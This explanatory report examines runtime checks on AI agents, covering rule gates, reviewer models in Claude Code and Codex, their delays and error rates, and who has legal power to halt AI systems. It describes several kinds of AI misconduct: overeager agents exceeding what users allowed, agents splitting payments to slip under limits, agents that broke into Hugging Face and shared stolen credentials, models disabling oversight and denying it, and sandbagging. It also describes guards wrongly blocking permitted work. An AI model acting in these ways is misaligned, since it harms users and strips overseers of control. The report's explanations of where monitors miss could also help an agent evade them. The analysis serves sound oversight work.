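A rule-based gate receives a proposed tool call, compares it with a written policy and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". In Uchibeke's specification, each agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do. One sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day.

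Suppose the agent asks to pay a supplier $6,000. The gate checks that the passport is active and covers payments. It then looks up the payment policy, and would deny the call if there were none. Because $6,000 is over the limit, the gate denies the payment and returns a code for the reason. It would allow a $3,000 payment unless the passport required a person's approval, in which case it would return "ask". Uchibeke's specification includes the "ask" verdict, but his reference software does not yet implement it.

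*AgentWall* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents that run on a personal computer. In its tests, the gate let an agent read a file in the project folder, blocked it from reading a private login key, and asked a person before allowing a command with administrator rights. The gate made one unexpected decision. It denied a command to delete a folder and its contents when it should have asked a person.

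A gate of this kind has access to the tool's name, its arguments and any records that the rules refer to, such as the amount already spent that day. It can't detect harm in the agent's reply to the user, because a reply isn't a tool call. For example, a medical agent can endanger a patient by giving advice that ignores an allergy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate whose rules researchers had verified with the proof-checking software Lean. Attacks that worked through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the guarded customer-service and travel tasks, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

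A rule-based checker gives repeatable verdicts when the records it relies on stay the same. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) ran one over 2,975 recorded tool calls, first after the tasks had finished and then as if they were still running, and the two verdicts matched on every call. Engineers can therefore test a new rule on last month's logs before they switch it on. The verdict can change if the records do. Under a daily cap, for example, a $3,000 payment may pass in the morning but fail in the afternoon, after other payments have used up most of the cap.

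The model can't override the gate's rules, but its proposals determine what the gate checks. If the gate refuses a payment of $6,000, the agent might propose two of $3,000, so a limit on each payment needs a cap on the total as well. The gate also can't prevent an unwanted action that its rules permit, such as paying the right amount to the wrong approved supplier.

Company policy first has to be translated into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to do this once for each version of the policy, and ordinary software then applies the rules without consulting a model. For an airline's customer-service policy, the translation took 40 calls to a model. A model on the researchers' own computers produced 10 rules, and a more powerful commercial model produced 14 for $1.02. Agents completed a statistically similar share of their tasks with either set. If the translation is wrong, the gate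 will make the same mistake every time, so a person should review the rules before they take effect.

The gate must also cover every relevant call. In OpenAI's development kit, a tool guardrail runs only on the tools a developer attaches it to. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. A sub-agent in the middle could therefore act without passing through either. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

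### How long the checks take

The fastest gates take almost no time. The compiled rules in *NOMOS* took 3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per decision on average. A check that consults a language model is much slower. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two such checks on the same NVIDIA A40, a graphics processor for data centres. One was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", and the other was the paper's own reviewer model, which also gives a reason and, if needed, a question for the user.

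The last column of the table multiplies the typical time by 100 to show the delay over a session with 100 tool calls.

| Check | Time per decision | Test conditions | Delay over 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS*, compiled rules | mean 0.003 ms | 1,801 replayed calls | 0.0003 s |
| *AgentWall*, rules | mean 0.198 ms, 95th percentile 0.745 ms | macOS, small test set | 0.02 s |
| Uchibeke, rules through a cloud service | median 53 ms, 95th percentile 63 ms, 99th percentile 76 ms | 1,000 decisions | 5.3 s |
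| Uchibeke, rules on a local set-up | median 174 ms | Local | 17 s |
| Llama Guard 3, classifier | 150 ms | One A40, 277 steps | 15 s |
| *SAFETY SENTRY*, reviewer model | 1,570 ms | One A40, 277 steps | 157 s |

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of decisions finish. It shows how slow the slower decisions are, which an average can hide. Uchibeke's cloud service had consistent decision times, with a 99th percentile less than 1.5 times the median. The *AgentWall* figure is less informative because the test set was so small that the 95th percentile was the slowest decision.

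The measurements don't all cover the same work. Uchibeke's gate verifies a signature and produces a signed record for each call, while the *NOMOS* figure covers only evaluating the rules. The gap between 3 microseconds and 53 milliseconds mostly reflects that extra work. Uchibeke's local set-up was slower than Llama Guard, so a fixed-rule gate isn't necessarily faster than a classifier.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the agent takes without the check. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and needed 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard added 4% to that, and the reviewer model added 42%. A user might not notice 4%, but 42% would stretch a ten-minute job to more than 14 minutes.

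Vendors quote similar speeds with less detail. Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane to govern and secure enterprise AI* (2026) repeats the security company Check Point's claim that its product responds in under 50 milliseconds. That is plausible for a small classifier or rules, but without the hardware, the percentile or the type of check, nobody can compare it with the figures in the table.

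An operator can save time by reserving slow checks for difficult calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a lookup in a fixed table takes microseconds, while a decision based on the task and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. It proposes a fast path for calls that the operator has verified as safe and a slow path for new or risky ones. If checks on 90 of 100 calls took 1 millisecond each and the other 10 calls went to a reviewer that took 1.57 seconds per call, the total delay would be about 16 seconds, compared with 157 if the reviewer examined every call. The rule that assigns calls to a path is also a safety control, because a dangerous call on the fast path never reaches the reviewer. Switching off checks for low-stakes calls altogether creates gaps that attackers can exploit.

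Strands Agents recommends running quick checks first, since a denial skips the remaining checks. This saves time only on refused calls. Most calls are harmless and still have to pass every check.

### Blocking and parallel checks

OpenAI's kit lets developers choose whether an input guardrail finishes before the main agent starts (blocking) or runs alongside it (parallel). OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

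The same choice arises for a single action. Suppose a check takes 300 milliseconds and the action takes 2 seconds:

| | Blocking check | Parallel check |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless action finishes after | 2.3 s | 2.0 s |
| A refusal arrives after | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Share of a harmful action already carried out | 0% | 15% |

The blocking check makes every harmless action take 15% longer. The parallel check adds no delay, but if the action deletes 1,000 files at a steady pace, 150 are gone by the time the refusal arrives. If the harness can't interrupt the action, all 1,000 are deleted. If the action is a payment that goes out in the first tenth of a second, the refusal comes too late to stop it.

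More generally, if the check takes $c$ seconds and the action takes $a$ seconds, a harmless action finishes after

$$T_{\text{blocking}} = c + a, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(c, a)$$

as long as the harness waits for the verdict before it moves on. A slow check makes the parallel arrangement more attractive and also less safe. With a reviewer that takes 1.57 seconds, running in parallel would save 1.57 seconds on the same action, but nearly 80% of a harmful action would be over before the verdict.

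A developer can sometimes avoid both drawbacks by running the check while the agent prepares an action and holding back only the final step. Suppose an agent takes 1.8 seconds to write a report before sending it. A 300-millisecond check on whether the recipient is allowed can run while the agent writes, so it finishes before the report is sent and adds no delay. This doesn't work for a check on the report's contents, which can't start until the text is ready.

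### What can follow a refusal

The simplest response to a failed check is to end the run. In OpenAI's kit, the software raises an error that stops the agent, and the surrounding application controls what message the user gets. This is quick, but it leaves the task unfinished, so a wrongful refusal deprives the user of all the remaining work.

The agent can also try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, when the check blocks an action as unsafe or unrelated to the task, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a different action from the same point. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of attempts. If the agent hasn't corrected the problem by the last attempt, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. Strands Agents has no built-in limit on retries that a check requests after the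 model has responded, so the developer has to count them or risk an endless loop.

Retries can take much longer than the check itself. With the times from *SAFETY SENTRY*, each retry would take about 5.3 seconds (3.75 for the agent and 1.57 for the reviewer), so three would take about 16 seconds.

Retries also give a misdirected agent more chances. In the attack tests in *NOMOS*, the agent made a new plan after each refusal and sometimes proposed several calls that used the attacker's account. A fixed rule refuses the same call however often the agent repeats it. But if a reviewer model catches a dangerous call 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 27% chance of letting at least one of three attempts through. A limit on retries therefore matters more when the check is a model than when it is a rule.

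Whether agents recover after a refusal depends partly on the check. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested agents against users who tried to talk them into forbidden actions. Among tasks that included a refusal, 91.7% still ended in the correct, safe state with a guard called Tool-Guard, compared with 64.6% with a checklist-based guard. The comparison somewhat favors Tool-Guard because nearly all of its refusals came in tasks with an attacker, where the safe outcome may require little more than not doing what the attacker asked. The checklist also interrupted about a quarter of the harmless tasks. In 101 of those, it never approved an action the user was entitled to, and 100 of them failed.

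For harmless work, such failures can matter more than a delay measured in milliseconds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that agents completed 64.77% of safe tasks with no guard, 63.76% with a rule-based guard that rarely intervened, and 11.33% with the guard that blocked the most.

The check can also suggest a safer way to reach the same goal, such as moving files to a recoverable folder when the agent has tried to delete them. Check Point, which sells controls for AI agents, calls this approach "agentic steering". According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, the company found that offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, while agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did with no security controls. Check Point ran the experiment in a research environment, not on its commercial product, and ETN gives no figures.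 The result is plausible, since an agent with a permitted route to its goal has less need to look for a forbidden one, but the claim comes from a company that wants to sell the method.

Check Point recommends an immediate automatic stop if an attacker has taken control of the agent. It considers another problem far more common, in which an agent pursues a legitimate task too stubbornly and uses a forbidden tool when it meets an obstacle. Steering the agent to a safe alternative makes sense in that case. But a hijacked agent and an overeager one may propose exactly the same command. When the check can't distinguish them and the consequences would be serious, the remaining option is to hold the action and ask a person, who then needs enough information to decide.

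## How often does in-line refusal miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one?

Error rates depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer model in Claude Code missed between 6% and 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. When outside researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Dangerous actions are rare in normal use, so most of what even a good check blocks is probably harmless.

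### How a reviewer model decides

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode runs read-only tools, such as file search, without review. It also skips review for edits to files inside the project, because version control can usually undo them. A reviewer model checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents.

The reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly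 asked for.

The review has two stages. First the model answers only "yes" or "no" to whether it should block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "yes", it reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

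After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over only after repeated blocks. The reviewer is meant to refuse one category of actions, which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent, but the task looks like a message from the user to the sub-agent's reviewer, so everything in it seems authorised. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible.

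According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, its coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Codex must request approval to go beyond those limits. With auto-review on, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a middle way between constant prompts and no oversight.

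The second agent receives the planned action and recent context, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. It can approve the action or reject it with a reason, and OpenAI says the system can also ask the user to confirm. The news site Claw Times reports that Codex found a safer alternative after more than half of the rejections in OpenAI's internal use. It also reports that the system ends a run after multiple denials.

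The sandbox prevents many kinds of harm without any review, but it limits what the reviewer sees. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the harms in its tests happen inside the agent's workspace, so they would never reach Codex's reviewer.

### What the developers measured

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them. The second stage cleared most of these, leaving 0.4% blocked. Without the second stage, an agent making 200 harmless calls would be wrongly stopped about 17 times instead of about once.

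The second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. On 52 real overeager actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set consists of actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

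Later tests gave somewhat better results. The reviewer missed 11% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, though Anthropic had chosen commands that were clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases. Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work may differ.

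Anthropic also used a model to review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The review found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

OpenAI's published figures are similar. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions, 0.7% of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads) and 3.9% of the cases in a benchmark called MonitoringBench, as relayed in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026). The 9.7% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because each company collected its own overeager actions.

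The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. It therefore rejected 0.9% of requests but 0.07% of all actions, so only about 8% of actions reached it. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. These figures don't measure how many of the rejections were wrong.

### What independent tests found

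*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of a kind that causes trouble in ordinary work, such as cancelling an old job when several jobs have similar names. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond the request. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142, or 19%.

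Two separate failures lie behind that figure. The reviewer never saw 51 of the unsafe actions, because they were edits to project files. Of the 91 it did see, it blocked 27. In general,

$$\text{share stopped} = \text{share that reaches the check} \times \text{share of those it blocks}$$

which here gives $0.64 \times 0.30 \approx 0.19$. A better reviewer would improve only the second factor. If a project folder contains files that control running systems, its owner should probably put edits to those files under review as well.

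The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined (31.9%), a slightly higher rate than the 29.7% for unsafe ones. On these requests, it did no better than blocking three actions in ten at random. It was more cautious in high-impact environments such as production systems, but this didn't help much. Auto mode's misses fell from 88% to 75% there, while wrongful stops rose from 9% to 35%.

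Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. A language model judged which actions were safe, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. The test predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August, but it targets a weakness that Anthropic also reports. Most of the misses the company examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

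Wu and colleagues tested commands whose effect depends on a file they call on. The same clean-up command, for example, may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. They built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands. In one task of each pair the command did what it was supposed to, and in the other it also destroyed something. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own reviewer. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent needed no approval.

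Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8% of dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. The report reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter threshold can't do.

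A decision took about 3.2 seconds, roughly the same with or without the report, and the sandbox added half a second for each allowed command. Caper can't undo anything that has left the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues cut off its network access. Caper would suit a code-editing agent much better than one that sends payments. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the paired tasks, so someone else should repeat the test.

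The table compares the main tests of auto mode that measured individual actions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' tool calls | – | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | – |
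| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

The reviewer does well when the action looks dangerous in itself and badly when the danger depends on exactly what the user meant. Its error rate on another test set may be several times lower or higher than on the agent's own work, so an operator should test it on the kind of work the agent will do.

Gates with fixed rules have a related problem if a model decides which rule applies. Yan used a model to sort tools into categories such as spending money or deleting something. When he simulated a ban on each category, the gate missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The model gave half of the ten hardest tools different action labels when it classified them repeatedly. The gate was supposed to ask the user when the model had low confidence, but that happened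 for only 3 of 120 tools.

### How often models refuse on their own

A reviewer matters less if the agent's own model refuses to do harm. Wu and colleagues also used SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which a legitimate development request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. With no approval step, GLM-5.3-Flash refused or stopped to ask in 9.1% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 1.0%. An agent could often avoid harm without refusing, by working more carefully. GLM completed 57.4% of tasks safely and caused harm in 19.7%, while DeepSeek completed 31.9% safely and caused harm in 52.7%. Neither is among the strongest current models.

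With auto mode, again using the substitute reviewer, GLM caused harm in 14.8% of the SABER tasks. The check therefore prevented about a quarter of the harm the model would otherwise have caused. With Caper, the rate was 6.7%.

Agents also fail often on other benchmarks. In OpenAgentSafety, they behaved unsafely in 49–73% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, and in Agent-SafetyBench, none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety (both cited in Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026, *SafetyDrift*). Agent-SafetyBench dates from 2024, so current models may score higher.

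Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test 72 attacks ten times each on several models. With no reviewer or permission checks, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, but this is weak evidence for the reviewer because there was almost nothing left for it to catch. The test is more informative about Codex, where auto-review cut the attack success rate by about 70%, to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version. The software developer Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, which is reasonable because the company chose the tester and published the comparison with its competitor.

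### Why most blocks are mistakes when danger is rare

Suppose agents at a large company make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. The company's check misses 10% of dangerous calls and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, though the error rates are close to the developers' own.

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
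| Harmless calls | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the blocks are right, even though the check catches nine dangerous calls out of ten. If $d$ is the share of calls that are dangerous, $m$ the share of those that the check misses and $w$ the share of harmless calls that it wrongly blocks, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are right} = \frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m) + (1-d)w}$$

When $d$ is tiny, the share depends far more on $w$ than on $m$. Halving the misses would raise the share from 1.8% to only 1.9%, while halving the wrongful blocks would raise it to 3.5%.

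The check can still be useful even though only a small share of its blocks stop dangerous calls. It blocks about 56 harmless calls for every dangerous one it stops. If the agent needs 30 seconds to find another route after each wrongful block, preventing one dangerous action adds 28 minutes of delay, which is worthwhile if that action would have deleted a customer database. If every wrongful block ended the whole job, the company would lose 56 jobs for each dangerous action prevented, and many companies would switch the check off.

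The company could have a person review every block. At 45 seconds each, the 5,090 blocks would take about 64 hours, compared with 12,500 hours for all million calls. But 98% of the blocked calls would be harmless, so the reviewer might soon start to overrule blocks by reflex, just as many users already approve prompts.

Wrongful blocks also add up within a long task. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is

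$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

Mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so some users would see several and others none. Those who see several are more likely to give up on the check. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that people frustrated by repeated false denials may disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions. That would also remove the protection against dangerous calls.

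The share of sessions with a denial doesn't show how many dangerous actions were blocked. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be right, but with a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, sessions of only 26 reviewed calls would produce the same 10% without a single dangerous action. Someone would have to examine the denials to find out how many were justified.

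A small test can miss a rate of wrongful blocks that is high enough to matter. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting. A gate that wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions would get the same result more than a third of the time, yet it would interrupt a 200-call task about four times on average. At its strictest setting, the *Parallax* gate blocked 18 of the 50, mostly because one of its classifiers was trained on the text of attacks and misclassified ordinary actions such as writing a file.

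### Harm spread over many harmless-looking steps

Some harm comes from a combination of steps that each look normal, as in the earlier example of the supplier invoices. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe a similar case, in which an agent summarising customer feedback saves customer data in a working file and emails the raw data to the team along with the summary. Auto mode's reviewer receives the earlier calls but not their results, so it may not detect that the file contains personal details.

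Their monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another in a single step. If $\mathbf{P}$ is the table of these probabilities and the agent is now at level $i$, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps is

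$$[\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

The monitor intervenes when the chance of a violation passes a threshold. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps.

In 72 test runs, this monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, which is the 94.7% detection rate that Perez cites, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing the model the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

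The study's design may make the monitor look better than it is. The same kind of rules that guide the monitor also determined which runs counted as violations. These rules mostly depend on which tools and files the agent used and not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as a violator. The study simulated each of 40 tasks about nine times. Dhodapkar and Pishori balanced the training and test sets by task category and outcome but did not confine each task to one set, so the monitor had probably trained on other runs of the test tasks.

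A bigger problem is that the type of task almost determined the outcome. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's results were nearly the same, and the study does not compare it with such a rule. The study therefore provides little evidence that following the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the type of task.

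Keeping track of earlier steps is still sensible, and it doesn't require probabilities. A harness could hold every outgoing message once the agent has read confidential records. This would catch the leak in the customer-feedback example, but in an office where most emails draw on something confidential, it would also hold most emails. To do better, the check would have to compare each message with the records.

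### A check that was switched off

A reviewer, however accurate, can only stop actions that are sent to it. OpenAI ran the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face without its production classifiers or auto-review, so no actions reached a reviewer. It also left out the standing instructions that tell Codex to stay within bounds.

OpenAI has since tried auto-review on rollouts (records of individual agent runs) from the incident. It says that in preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested. That is promising, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and a recording can't show what an agent would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked it.

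Whether catching most dangerous actions is enough depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a run contains 20 dangerous actions and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others (invented figures). The reviewer is almost certain to flag at least one, so a rule that halts the run at the first flag would work well. But if the agent receives a refusal and carries on, there is an 88% chance that the reviewer misses at least one action, which could be the theft of a password. In July the agents shared the credentials they found, so a miss in one run could help the agents in others.

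A hacking test also needs a check that can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in this evaluation as unsafe. The test required attacks, so leaving those classifiers on would have spoiled it. A check that refused only actions against systems outside the test would have let the models attack their assigned targets.

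OpenAI's instructions to the model may also help. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that the production version of Codex, with its standing instructions, could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% relative to the baseline. But instructions work only if the model follows them. OpenAI now plans to put high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network controls and to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. Neither step requires OpenAI to block the hacking that a test is supposed to measure.

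## Who has the authority to stop an AI system, and to restart it?

A developer decides which checks apply to its own models, which is why OpenAI could run its July evaluation without classifiers or a reviewer. Other parties can stop an AI agent, but each usually controls only part of it. The company that uses the agent can revoke its credentials, a cloud provider can cut off its servers, and a government may be able to order the developer to withdraw the model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, and the public version stayed offline for 19 days. No AI-specific law set out when the government could do this or what had to happen before the models came back.

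### Who controls what

| Holder | What it controls | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its classifiers and any service the developer runs | The state |
| Deploying organisation | The harness, credentials, approval rules and its own shutdown | The developer or cloud provider, by cutting off service; the state |
| User | Approval of actions and interruption of her own session | The deploying organisation, through its settings |
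| Cloud provider | The servers and network it rents out | The state |
| State | Whatever the law lets it order | Courts and the legislature |

The developer writes the refusal policy and decides how cautious it should be. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It released the same underlying model to a small group of cyber-defenders with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. A developer can also withdraw a model from every service it runs, but loses most of this power if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Perez finds that the leading developers' safety frameworks provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running.

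The deploying organisation is usually best placed to stop a particular agent, since it controls the harness and the credentials. It can't make the model answer a request that the developer's classifiers block. The developer can refuse to supply the model but can't cancel a job in the deploying organisation's systems.

A user can reject an action or interrupt her own session, but if she notices that an agent in another department is paying the wrong suppliers, she can usually only report it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted rules that require refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could divide authority over its agents in the same way, provided that someone answers the recommendations quickly. People who aren't users, such as a child beside an overheating oven, may not have anyone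 to report to.

A cloud provider can switch off the machines it rents out, but it may know little about what an agent on them is doing, and the customer may be able to move to another provider. A provider can also have evidence of a problem without the authority to act on it. Researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider and one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June withdrawal. Amazon told Anthropic, which could change the classifiers, and the government, which could apply legal pressure. Perez proposes giving public authorities emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level.

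The state can overrule all the private parties where it has the legal power, and companies sometimes comply with its requests even where it doesn't. In June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

Older safety laws limit the government's power to stop dangerous activity. In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the labor secretary must first ask a court for an order. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order when a lawsuit isn't practical, but the order lasts at most 60 days. A court hearing can prevent a wrongful stop, whereas a time limit reduces the damage from one, but the time limit is more practical for a fast-moving AI system because it doesn't delay the stop.

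### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a kill switch is only one part of a stop, and that the law has to answer four questions:

1. What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, and who may object?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, check or contest one?

Stopping an escalator is simple. The button stops the steps, anyone may press it, and people can see the danger and recognise it without special training. In a chemical plant, technical standards and operating licences set the shutdown thresholds in advance, and trained operators carry out the shutdown. On a railway, a passenger who sees a fire in her carriage can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers check the alarm and coordinate the stop with other trains.

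AI agents are a harder case because no single party has all the relevant information. The developer knows how the model behaves, the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the user may be the first to see the harm. Perez argues that the law provides no way to combine their accounts. The same problem can arise inside one company. At OpenAI, responders knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who could have ordered a wider halt did not.

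The evidence may also be unreliable. In experiments that Perez cites, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and later denied it, or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. They are still a good reason to base a decision to stop a model on records it can't edit, such as network logs, as well as on its own reports.

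### What 40 laws, standards and company policies require

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 include 13 state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those 13 as one would raise the share with a binding requirement from 17.5% to 25%, so Perez's counting method only partly explains the low figure.

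Of the seven, only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly provide for stopping a service or its use. For example, Chinese rules from 2026 for AI that imitates human interaction require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it.

The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that never built that function. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government without a dedicated institution.

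Vietnam divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he examined.

The survey covers only rules written for AI, but governments can use other laws against an AI system too. The survey leaves out vehicle codes and export-control law, for example. Texas must suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't in safe condition, and the US government used export-control law in June. A government may therefore have the power to stop an AI system even if its AI law doesn't mention stopping, but companies then have little idea when it will use that power.

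### The EU's stop button and its power of recall

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the general-purpose models on which many products run. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this procedure, and no public authority has the power to use it.

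Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic tool after a suspicious result, for example, would have to set its own criteria for switching it back on.

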